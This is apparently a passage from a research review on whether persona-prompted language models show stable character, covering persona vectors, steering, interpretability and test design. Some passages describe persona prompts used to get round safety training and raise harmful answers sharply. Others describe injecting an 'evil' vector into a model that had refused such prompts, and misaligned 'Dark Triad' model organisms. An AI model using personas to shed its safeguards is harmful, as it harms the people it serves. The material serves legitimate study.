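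Trait words can also change a text in ways the researcher did not intend. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write advertisements for people with particular traits. This was not persona prompting, because the traits belonged to the audience, but it shows how trait words can affect a text. For people who were "open to new experiences and artistic", the model described a smartwatch as "a timepiece of art" (in the published translation from Chinese). For "down-to-earth and traditional" people, it wrote about health data, calls and payments. The adjectives changed both the style and which features of the watch the advertisement mentioned.

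Ten psychology students correctly identified the intended trait in every message. Yet when 189 people compared the messages, only one of the four combinations of trait and product worked as intended, with conscientious people preferring the flu-vaccine message written for them. In a second study, Xu and colleagues fixed the product's main features in the prompt and varied only the style. Messages matched to the reader's personality then had an advantage across several traits and topics. Readers can therefore recognise a trait in a text that doesn't have its intended effect. Similarly, a persona that does well on a questionnaire or with a panel of raters may still not have its intended effect.

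### People answer questionnaires with words too

Human questionnaires have a similar problem. Arnulf and colleagues (2014) used language-processing programs to measure how similar survey items were in meaning, and from this alone they predicted much of the correlation between people's answers. Somebody who agrees that "my manager inspires me" will probably also agree that "I look up to my manager", because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. A researcher might think the correlation reveals something about leadership when it largely follows from the wording. Their surveys were mostly about leadership and motivation at work, and the method did much worse on a personality test, so the result does not fully apply to the Big Five.

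Overlap in meaning between test statements weakens some of the evidence that models have traits. Serapio-García and colleagues count it in a model's favour when high agreeableness scores go with low aggression scores, as they do in people. But an agreeable person is by definition not very aggressive, so a model that understood both sets of statements could reproduce the link without having either trait. The researchers suspect that models do this with the skills they use for other language tasks, which would explain why larger and fine-tuned models do better.

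The meaning of questionnaire items can explain why certain answers go together, but not how a particular person will answer. A program that uses only the meanings of "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" can predict that Anna will agree with one and reject the other, but not which one she will agree with. It can predict this for a prompted model, because the prompt already describes the character as talkative. Psychologists can check a person's self-rating against something outside the questionnaire, such as friends' opinions or the person's behavior at a party. A model's questionnaire score can be checked in the same way, but only against what the model does after it is given the prompt.

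The HEXACO study by Li and colleagues contrasts models, which match meanings, with people, who judge from emotion and social norms. That contrast is too sharp for questionnaires, because people also match meanings when they fill them in, and the study's human trait scores came from a questionnaire. But Anna's rating describes, perhaps poorly, years of talking or keeping quiet. A prompted character has no past conduct to describe, although the default persona does have habits that training has put into the model's weights. When a prompted character calls itself honest, the statement can only be a forecast of how it will act. The proposers in the Ultimatum Game acted as they were described, but ERNIE 4.0's cruel persona did not.

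## What happens inside a model that has been given a persona?

A prompted character has no past conduct to draw on, but the prompt must change the network's internal activity while the model answers. Researchers can look for this change in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A change that only records the prompt's words would be evidence of word-level matching. But if the same change produces new behaviour when those words are absent, the model must represent the trait more generally.

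### From two sets of answers to a persona vector

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If honest answers tend to produce points in one region and dishonest answers tend to produce points in another, the line from the dishonest group to the honest group gives a direction for honesty.

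A persona vector is such a direction. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they had a model answer questions under one instruction that called for the trait and another that called for its absence. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted:

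v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If its activations average (3, 7) over answers with the trait and (1, 7) over answers without it, the vector is the difference, (2, 0). Averaging removes most of what varies from question to question, and subtracting removes what the two sets share. To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. At a strength of 1.5, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (4, 4). Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, suggests this as a possible remedy for unwanted effects of fine-tuning.

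Zeng and colleagues had a language model score each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points, and they called the rest intractable. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one, while gpt-oss had 29, 18 and 6. Steering had the largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy.

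The natural traits describe the default persona. In both models, they included all nine traits of a diligent agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. Of 17 traits that a clinician might show, six were natural in both models, and a psychologist who had not seen the results marked all six as desirable. Steering may seem to have little effect on natural traits partly because a trait that already scores 70 or more can gain at most 30 points.

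A persona prompt can fail even when the model has a usable direction for the trait. gpt-oss refused to write the examples when its instructions included "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average into a vector. They instead took the vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, which then showed the trait, though its written reasoning still contained some refusals. A similar reason may explain why the cruel persona hardly changed ERNIE 4.0's moral judgments, but we can't tell from its answers alone.

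### What else a vector can pick up

A persona vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets of answers, including those that have little to do with the trait. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), the example prompt for high extraversion describes an outgoing, energetic person and also asks for "a lively and sociable tone", so the resulting vector could represent the tone as much as the person. To find a direction for formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a pair of prompts that contrasts a professional email with a text message to a friend, which also differ in medium and audience. Zeng and colleagues cite that paper for a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one vector as correct.

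Vectors seem to tolerate some changes in the prompts used to create them. *PERSONA* (2026) used contrasting prompts written by different language models, including small open ones, and the resulting vectors still worked well in Llama 3 8B. However, different models asked to write prompts for an extravert may well choose many of the same words.

Vectors are also better at detecting a trait than at controlling it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering towards Big Five traits depended heavily on context, and that an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the vector. A persona prompt can therefore strongly influence a model's immediate behavior.

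A character's traits are also not independent of each other. Zeng and colleagues added trait vectors to Qwen two at a time, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other badly, but this never happened when one of the two was natural. A prompt that asks for several unusual traits may cause similar interference, although the researchers tested only vectors.

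### Late layers and shared activations

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that distinguish one persona from another. They used 14 personas: the Big Five traits, five ethical positions such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism, and four political outlooks. They gave three 32-layer models statements that fitted a persona and statements that did not, and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations for the two groups of statements were furthest apart in the last third of the layers, with the clearest separation in the final layer of Llama 3 8B.

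However, the early layers already separated the two groups to some extent. A silhouette score measures how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the other, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are fully separate. For the Big Five statements in Llama 3, the score was between 0.50 and 0.64 near the start and about 0.8 at the end. Vocabulary probably explains much of the early separation, since the model has done little processing by then. The distance between the groups grew much more, from about 0.4 to 27, but distances also grow when all activations get larger.

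Cintas and colleagues searched the 4,096 positions in Llama's final layer for those with unusual activations for each persona. The five ethical personas shared 719 positions, or 17.6 per cent of the layer, and each had only 15 to 57 of its own. The political personas shared 386 and each had 84 to 227 of its own, and the figures for the Big Five were similar. The large overlap among the ethical personas may reflect only that the sentences are about ethics, so it need not mean that the model confuses a utilitarian with a nihilist.

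Individual traits were harder to tell apart from one another. When the researchers used these activations to pick out agreeable statements from those of all Big Five personas, only 42 per cent of the statements they picked were agreeable ones, compared with 90 per cent for neuroticism. Similar activations for different traits could help explain why models that play one trait often add others, but this study cannot establish that. The models only read statements and never played a persona, so the results show where a model represents what sort of person would say something. Cintas and colleagues also did not change any activations to see whether the output would change.

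### A personality score without a questionnaire

If a trait has a direction, researchers can measure where a model lies along it without asking the model to rate itself. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do this for the Big Five. They prompt a model to show a trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally, and they average the activations for each set of answers. A language model judges the first two sets on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives a high and a low score. The model's own score lies between them:

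score = low + c × (high − low)

c = (neutral − avoid) · (show − avoid) / |show − avoid|²

In the second formula, the words stand for average activations, the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and c is how far the neutral answers lie along the line from "avoid" to "show". In the two-number layer above, "show" is (3, 7) and "avoid" is (1, 7). If "neutral" is (1.5, 9), then c = (0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25. If the "show" answers are judged at 90 and the "avoid" answers at 10, the model's score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30.

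Ma and colleagues report that these scores are substantially more stable than those from existing methods, even when the questionnaire or the assigned role varies. Some of this stability comes from the design of the method, which averages over many answers, ignores whatever does not lie along the line (such as the 9 in the example), and keeps c between 0 and 1. The scores may still be a better measure, but stability alone cannot show that, because a measure can be stable and still be wrong.

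They object that questionnaires confuse a performed persona with the model's own dispositions. Yet both ends of their scale come from personas that the model performs on request. Their theory does not remove this difficulty. It assumes that adopting a persona shifts activations along a single direction, apart from a small remainder, and its first lemma essentially restates this assumption as a conclusion.

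### Distance from the assistant

The neutral answers in that method come from the default persona. *The Assistant Axis* compares this persona with 275 others, including consultants and ghosts. The researchers had three models answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role, kept the answers that played the role, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction in which the roles differed most ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to evaluators and analysts. The default persona was 3 per cent of the range from the evaluator and analyst end.

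Nearly every role therefore moves a model in the same direction along this axis, whatever else the role changes. In Qwen 3 32B, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but does little to identify the character that has replaced it.

The drift the researchers saw in conversations about emotional problems and the model's own awareness was movement along this axis. Practical questions and clearly limited tasks kept the models close to the assistant, while requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away.

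The content of a user's message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position in its next answer, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. That may be right, but each conversation kept to one subject, so much about the earlier messages can be inferred from the latest one. A model's activations will also differ between writing about grief and writing about spreadsheets, even if its character has not changed.

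The axis does affect behaviour, however. When the researchers stopped activations from falling below the assistant's typical value on the axis, the rate of harmful answers fell by almost 60 per cent on prompts that used a persona to get round safety training. The models' scores on four tests of ability hardly fell.

In one of their conversations, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps people with insider trading. Its activations moved out of the assistant's range, and moved further when the user asked about the broker's background. They returned to that range when the user asked for explanations and practical advice, even though nobody had told Qwen to stop being the broker. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had given unethical information in answer to the earlier questions.

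### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers usually find persona vectors with prompts that name the trait, so a vector for cruelty could partly detect the word "cruel". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* addresses the same problem for moral judgment, in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and no assigned persona. The researchers gave the models pairs of short phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and measured whether approving or disapproving words were more likely to come next. A model component that changes these probabilities could respond to moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any standard, or to the word "morally" in the prompt.

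To tell these apart, the researchers added pairs that involve other standards, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip). Other pairs described things without evaluating conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Every phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once followed by only "is". Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed: 80 moral, 107 about other standards and 40 descriptive.

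They then tested attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the run on the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved. In an earlier search, almost every head had seemed to affect moral pairs more than comparison pairs, so they divided each head's effect by the total for all heads. If one head moves the answer by 0.02 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.40, its share is 5 per cent.

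In each model, the researchers tested the ten heads that had looked most specific to morality in the earlier search. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other standards (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent in 400 scenarios from an existing collection, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent. The heads matter for moral judgment, but they also contribute to judgments about prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence.

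A second kind of component responded mostly to the word "morally" itself. The researchers used a program that breaks activations down into a few learned patterns, called features, and selected the ones that had seemed moral. In one small Llama model, the average activation of these features on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end. On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" became the last word. These features show word-level matching inside a model, but they captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so they do not represent everything the model does.

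After these controls, only a small specifically moral effect remained. When asked which standard applied to a phrase, the models agreed with the annotators 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or replacing the internal direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent, and affected other pairs less or not at all.

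A single direction also shifted moral, non-moral and descriptive judgments alike in every model. If personas act through this shared mechanism, an evil persona might favour what is bad in general. That would be consistent with the finding that some models played four different dark traits in nearly the same way, but the study included no personas, so the connection is a guess. The study's more definite lesson for persona vectors is that a component can look specific to a concept until researchers add the right comparison.

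### Characters trained into the weights

Later text can outweigh a persona prompt. Training can instead put a character into the model's weights, as companies do with the default persona. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this with 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious assistant. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. One model generated answers in character, and the researchers trained three smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to prefer those answers to their own. They then trained each smaller model on 10,000 reflections it had generated about its character and 2,000 conversations it had generated with itself.

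To see which characters would last, Maiya and colleagues asked the models 500 questions and told them, in eight different ways, to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the answer. Models that had only a persona prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering with vectors preserved the character much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. Trained characters lasted best on average.

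This is a hard test for a prompted persona because the new instruction cancels the one that created it. A model that drops the persona when told to has not necessarily played it badly. The test shows which characters persist after the prompt changes, and the trained ones mostly did.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it finds all answers by a character and makes no false guesses, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Versions trained without the reflections and conversations scored 0.79, 0.84 and 0.66, so a single ordinary answer in the context could pull a partly trained character back towards the default.

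The classifier may have recognised style more than values. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own manner. Maiya and colleagues present this as typical of character training, which they say changes manner more than content. Training Llama to be malicious did change content, however, and its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 67 to 54 per cent, perhaps because the training examples included subtly wrong answers. The researchers also found the trained characters more coherent than the prompted ones, but the model that judged coherence had also played the characters for training.

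Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used much less training material. They fine-tuned models on questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and compared the results with data from 318 people. They report that training on as few as 36 items made the models behave much like antisocial people on other measures. In Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, persona prompts changed self-descriptions far more than behaviour. Training a model on a few statements about itself may activate a broader idea of a dark character than prompting does. This is evidence that the trait spreads to new tasks, but it does not show that the trait would survive a prompt telling the model to be kind.

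A prompt can override even a heavily trained character. Without an assigned persona, the three models in *The Assistant Axis* gave harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of a set of harmful questions. With persona prompts written to bypass their safety training, they did so 65 to 89 per cent of the time.

### Mechanism and disposition

Persona vectors make pure word-level matching hard to defend as an explanation. A steered model can show a trait when answering an ordinary question, even if nothing in the context names the trait. If the vector only made certain words more likely, that might explain hyperbole, which is mostly a matter of vocabulary, but it would explain hallucination less well, because false statements have no vocabulary of their own.

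Concept-level matching remains possible, and the way researchers construct the vectors even suggests it. A persona vector averages the answers a model gives when told to show a trait, so it captures whatever the model takes an agreeable or evil character to be like. If that idea is a stereotype, the vector is a direction for the stereotype. No step in the method compares the answers with the behaviour of real agreeable people. The idea probably comes from human text. In *The Assistant Axis*, the main differences between roles looked nearly the same in Gemma 2 before its training as an assistant. (The untrained version was reading the trained version's answers, so this shows that it could tell the roles apart, not that it could play them.)

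The HEXACO study by Li and colleagues treats semantic matching as a reason to deny that models judge as people do. Using it as a reason to deny that models have a stable character would confuse a mechanism with a disposition. Salt dissolves because water pulls its ions apart, and this explanation doesn't make it any less soluble. Similarly, a woman may be honest because she learned as a child to associate lying with shame, but she still has an honest disposition if she tells the truth in situations her parents never thought of. A model's honesty could consist entirely of associations learned from text and be just as stable, provided the state produced by the prompt lasts and keeps guiding its answers.

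Prompted personas are weakest on that last condition. The directions for traits come from training and last, but the prompt sets where along them the model starts, and later messages can move it. Fleeson's account of traits allows this movement if it centres on the character's own average. In the broker conversation, Qwen returned to the assistant's average instead. That was only one conversation, though, and the user kept asking for the kind of help an assistant gives, so the persona had little opportunity to act like a broker.

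Training stores a character in the model's weights, while a prompted character depends only on its description, which can also keep the character consistent as long as the model keeps using it. Models given ADHD personas still used their descriptions when they filled in a questionnaire after 18 turns, even though observers saw fewer symptoms in what they said.

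## Which tests could tell stable character from semantic matching?

Word-level matching, concept-level matching and stable character often lead to the same answer. If an honest persona returns a lost wallet, any of the three could explain it. A useful test needs cases where the three explanations predict different answers, and researchers should write down the predictions before running the model.

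In the table, concept-level matching means the model works out each answer afresh from what the context suggests, so other text can override the persona. Stable character means a pattern of choices carries over from one case to the next.

| Test | Word-level matching | Concept-level matching | Stable character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona reworded to share no words with the cases | The persona's effect mostly disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
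| Life story in place of adjectives | Answers follow the story's incidental words | Answers follow the type of person the story suggests, including job and background | Choices match those under the adjectives, case by case |
| Trait stated through a negation ("never deceitful") | Answers resemble a deceitful persona's | Answers resemble an honest persona's | Answers resemble an honest persona's |
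| Two cases that differ by one decisive word | Nearly the same answer to both | The answer changes as readers would expect of such a character | The answer changes as the persona's other choices suggest |
| Related traits that call for different choices | Answers differ only where the trait words differ | The traits blur into one good or bad character | Each trait keeps its own pattern |
| New behaviour forecast in advance | Word overlap gives the best forecast | Readers' expectations give the best forecast | The persona's earlier choices improve on readers' expectations |
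| Text-similarity baseline | A program that counts shared words predicts the answers | Only a program that captures meaning predicts them | Earlier choices add to either program's predictions |

Most of these tests can rule out word-level matching, but a model that always drew on one detailed stereotype could pass nearly all of them. The tests can therefore show that a persona is more than a brief association, but not that it doesn't depend on stereotypes.

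### Writing the personas and the cases

Honesty and kindness would suit such a study. A model that simply plays a good person will often seem to have both traits, but they can call for different choices. When a friend asks whether her dull novel is ready for a publisher, a blunt, honest character says no, while a kind, dishonest one praises it. A lost wallet mainly tests honesty, and a sick neighbour who needs shopping mainly tests kindness. Setting each trait high or low gives four characters. The study also needs the default persona and paraphrases of "helpful assistant", like those of Luz de Araujo and Roth, to measure the effect of wording alone.

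Each character is described in five ways: a list of adjectives, a second list that shares no words with the first or with the cases, a description that negates the opposite traits, a life story and an interview. Format can matter even when the content stays the same. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models given demographic personas used fewer group-marking words in their self-descriptions when the prompt used names or an interview format. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes two similar options for simulating real survey respondents, a written summary of their answers or the original questions and answers laid out as a conversation.

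A life story can convey honesty without naming it. For example, a woman might notice on the bus that a cashier gave her too much change, and ride back to return it. But the story also shows that she takes the bus and has time to spare, and the model's answers may be based on its associations with such people. A test therefore needs several stories per character, with different jobs, ages and countries, and its cases should not repeat situations from the stories, such as dealing with a cashier.

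Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, came close to this part of the design with situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic problem and offer several reasonable responses. Experts wrote 20 police scenarios, each with six responses matching the six HEXACO traits, and a language model generated variations. The personas were police officers with a name, a background and a scene based on a police memoir. Yost and colleagues report that the personas' choices were stable across runs and that the resulting trait scores predicted performance on other tests. However, their main results come from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and they built each persona around an archetype such as "Tough Cop". Stable choices could therefore show that the model knows the archetype well.

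Paired cases need a control for the edit itself. Schröder and colleagues changed a decisive word or phrase in each moral scenario, but a model may also react to an edit that changes nothing important. A better measure is

decisive effect = (change after a decisive edit) − (change after a harmless edit)

Suppose an honest persona supports a campaign to free prisoners in 90 per cent of runs. Its support falls to 30 per cent when the prisoners are guilty, but only to 85 per cent when the campaign moves to another town. The decisive effect is the difference between these two drops, 55 points. The cases should be new, so that the model cannot have memorised them, and in half of the runs they should follow a long conversation about something else.

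### Forecasting the answers

Researchers can run half of the cases, then predict the persona's choices in the other half from four sources: its own earlier choices, the default persona's answers, readers who have seen only the persona prompt, and a program that compares texts. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes two such simple baselines, the same model without a persona and random guessing.

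The comparison between readers and the persona's own past is the most informative. Suppose readers expect an honest character to tell the truth 90 per cent of the time, but in the first half the persona did so only 50 per cent of the time when the truth would hurt somebody. In new cases of this kind, it tells the truth 55 per cent of the time. If a forecast is the probability p and the event happens at rate r, the average squared error is

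r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

This gives 0.37 for the readers' forecast and 0.25 for the forecast from past choices, so the persona has a consistent habit that readers did not expect. If the two forecasts did equally well, the persona might still be stable, but it would show nothing beyond the stereotype.

The simplest text-similarity baseline counts the words that the persona prompt shares with each possible answer. A better one uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The baseline then picks the answer closest to the prompt.

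The useful cases are the ones this program gets wrong. For example, a woman must choose between admitting that she stole money and staying loyal to the friend who helped her. "Stole" sounds dishonest and "loyal" sounds virtuous, so the program may well pick the wrong answer for an honest character. Suppose the program picks the honest answer in 150 of 200 cases, and the honest persona does so in 180, including 35 of the 50 that the program missed. Those 35 answers are evidence against simple similarity. But if the default persona also gives 33 of them, the persona prompt has added almost nothing. A dishonest persona is a better test because its answers should differ from the default.

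A text-similarity baseline does best on questionnaires. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that a sentence encoder could match 77 to 81 per cent of questionnaire statements to the right trait or value, but only 11 to 26 per cent of possible replies to real users' questions.

They then rewrote the statements to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In a Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in eight models' ratings before the rewriting and 24 per cent after it. Random grouping would give about 9 per cent. The drop was smaller and less certain for a questionnaire about values. Recognisable wording therefore seems to produce much of the models' consistency on personality tests. However,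 some of the drop may have occurred because the new statements measure the trait less well, since many talkative people do not outlast everybody else. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop this explains.

The choice of program matters too. The programs in *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) did well on surveys about work but explained only 0.4 per cent of the variance on a personality test. They also treated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as nearly the same. Newer programs do better on personality. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) found that the further apart two personality statements were in meaning, the weaker the correlation between people's answers to them.

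*Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* presents a fine-tuned model that predicts these correlations from text alone. But some such models have learned from people's answers. One in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) learned from 200,000 pairs of statements and their observed correlations. A model like this already contains information about human traits, so its success would not show that a persona merely follows words. A study should include a word counter to test the word-level account and an encoder not trained on people's answers to test the concept-level one.

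### People who have the trait and people who play it

A fair comparison needs one group of people who are high or low in honesty and answer as themselves, and another group who get the model's persona prompt and answer in character. A control group should answer as themselves twice, to show how much answers change without any instruction.

Suppose dishonest people accept 50 per cent of the sacrifices in a set of dilemmas, and a model with a dishonest persona accepts 95 per cent. If people asked to play a dishonest character accept 90 per cent, most of the gap comes from role-playing, but if they accept 55 per cent, most of it comes from the model.

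Research on faking provides a template for such tests. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* describes an experiment where people completed an extraversion questionnaire twice, two days apart. The second time, 86 people faked high scores to win an attractive job, 88 faked low scores to avoid an unattractive one, and 86 answered normally. The researchers gave no advice on how to fake, so participants had to rely on their own ideas of an extravert, much as a model does when its prompt only names the trait.

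How much people's scores change depends on the trait and the circumstances. *Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) compared teacher-training applicants' scores in a low-stakes and a high-stakes test. Scores rose by d = 0.94 for emotional stability but by only 0.19 for agreeableness. In *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, instructions to fake changed conscientiousness scores by just 0.24 and neuroticism scores by −0.13.

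Making people choose between statements can also limit faking on questionnaires. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* found that faking had very small effects on such tests in most cases. The effects were generally larger in experiments than in real workplaces, so a laboratory study may overstate how much people exaggerate in practice.

None of these studies can replace the missing comparison group. Job applicants want to look good, while a person playing a villain wants to look bad. The participants also rated themselves instead of judging dilemmas. Researchers would need to recruit people to role-play and judge the same cases as the model. They should also match the conditions, since a person remembers earlier answers and a model in a new conversation does not. One solution is to give each person a small random set of cases and have the model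 answer the same set in one conversation.

### How many wordings and situations?

Generalisability theory separates the sources of variation in a score and estimates how reliable a study would be with more or fewer measurements. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essay marks, which are meant to compare writers but also depend on the task and the marker. A persona study compares personas instead of writers, and wordings and situations take the place of tasks and markers.

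Four variances matter:

- P, the variance between personas' true averages
- PW, the persona-by-wording variance, which is large if a new wording changes some personas more than others
- PS, the persona-by-situation variance, which is large if a new situation does
- R, the residual, which includes chance

A wording that raises every persona's score equally does not affect the comparison between them, so the formula leaves that out. If every persona meets all w wordings in all s situations, then

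reliability = P / (P + PW/w + PS/s + R/(w × s))

Suppose P is 0.40, PW is 0.20, PS is 0.30 and R is 0.10. With one wording and one situation, the ratio is 0.40 / 1.00, or 0.40. With five wordings crossed with ten situations, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.002), or 0.85. The table shows other combinations.

| Wordings | Situations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.53 |
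| 1 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.85 |

With these variances, testing a thousand dilemmas under one persona prompt is less reliable than testing ten dilemmas under five prompts. Repeating identical runs helps even less than adding dilemmas. With one prompt and one dilemma, repetition could at most remove the residual variance, which would raise reliability from 0.40 to 0.44.

A value of 0.40 for a single observation is not low by human standards, because people's behaviour at single moments is no more consistent.

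The formula counts all persona-by-situation variance as error, because it concerns a persona's general level. But a ruthless character who always softens towards children has a stable pattern too. To find out how reliably a persona behaves in one particular situation, a researcher can move PS to the top:

reliability in one situation = (P + PS) / (P + PS + PW/w + R/w)

With five wordings, this gives 0.70 / 0.76, or 0.92. Like a person, a persona can behave very consistently within one situation but still be hard to judge from that situation alone.

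### Separating traits from methods

High reliability does not rule out a stereotype. Suppose a model gives every good character the best answer and every bad character the worst, in all wordings and situations. The other three variances are zero and reliability is 1, even though the model answers identically for a liar and a bully.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for this problem. It is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. The table below uses invented figures for a large set of personas whose honesty and kindness are set independently. Reliabilities are in brackets.

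| | Honesty, questionnaire | Kindness, questionnaire | Honesty, choices | Kindness, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty, questionnaire** | (0.95) | | | |
| **Kindness, questionnaire** | 0.70 | (0.94) | | |
| **Honesty, choices** | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| **Kindness, choices** | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 | (0.83) |

Convergent validity is weak here, because the two measures of the same trait correlate at only 0.35 and 0.33. Discriminant validity is even weaker, because these correlations barely exceed the 0.30 and 0.28 between different traits measured in different ways, and are far below the 0.70 and 0.60 between different traits measured in the same way. So the method affects the scores more than the trait does, and both methods mostly measure general goodness. If the personas had distinct traits, the same-trait correlations might be 0.75 and the others close to 0.10. The reliabilities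 could be the same in both cases.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these criteria to 56 benchmarks by checking whether tests of the same ability rank models similarly. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a grid with paraphrase, translation and persona prompts as methods. A good measurement in that grid should stay stable when the persona changes, but a study of character would need to measure the persona itself.

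Existing results look more like the failing pattern. Song and colleagues ranked the Big Five traits and ten values by how strongly each of eight models showed them. Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. These rankings correlated much less (0.11 to 0.31) with rankings based on the probabilities the models assigned to various replies to real questions.

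They also tested eight demographic personas, such as a left-wing person or someone over 80. The personas changed the questionnaire scores in roughly the same pattern as the differences between real groups, with average similarities of 0.60 and 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the replies, the average was −0.03. This suggests that these personas resemble people mainly on questionnaires. But the replies may be a weak measure, because the intended value explained only about 8 per cent of the variation even in people's own ratings of them, compared with 2 per cent by chance. The personas also specified groups rather than traits, so a persona defined by a trait such as honesty might do better.

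### Tests made for people and tests made for models

Questionnaires and behaviour may agree poorly because human traits are the wrong categories for a model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models without assigned personas formed five very consistent scales. But these self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of a sample of the models' replies. Claude Opus 4.6's answers rated it much less guarded than the average model, while the raters thought it slightly more guarded. Only wordiness showed much agreement (0.40), and that figure was uncertain because the sample had just 25 models.

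Better categories therefore do not make a model's self-description a good guide to its behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends behavioural tests that are close to the tasks models do and based on a strong theory of what the test should cover.

*Position* (2025) argues for tests designed for AI, partly because comparing scores between people and models requires measurement invariance: the same answer has to mean the same thing in both. A common model of an answer is

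answer = starting level + (loading × trait) + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose people's agreement with "I would never take a bribe" rises with their honesty, but a chatbot agrees whatever its persona because it was trained to. The statement's loading is then zero for the chatbot, and a score of 5 doesn't measure the persona's honesty. Researchers can test for invariance by estimating these quantities separately for people and personas and comparing them.

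### What makes a result unreadable

Several design faults can produce a result that fits any explanation. The most basic are omitting the default persona and reusing the prompt's wording in the test.

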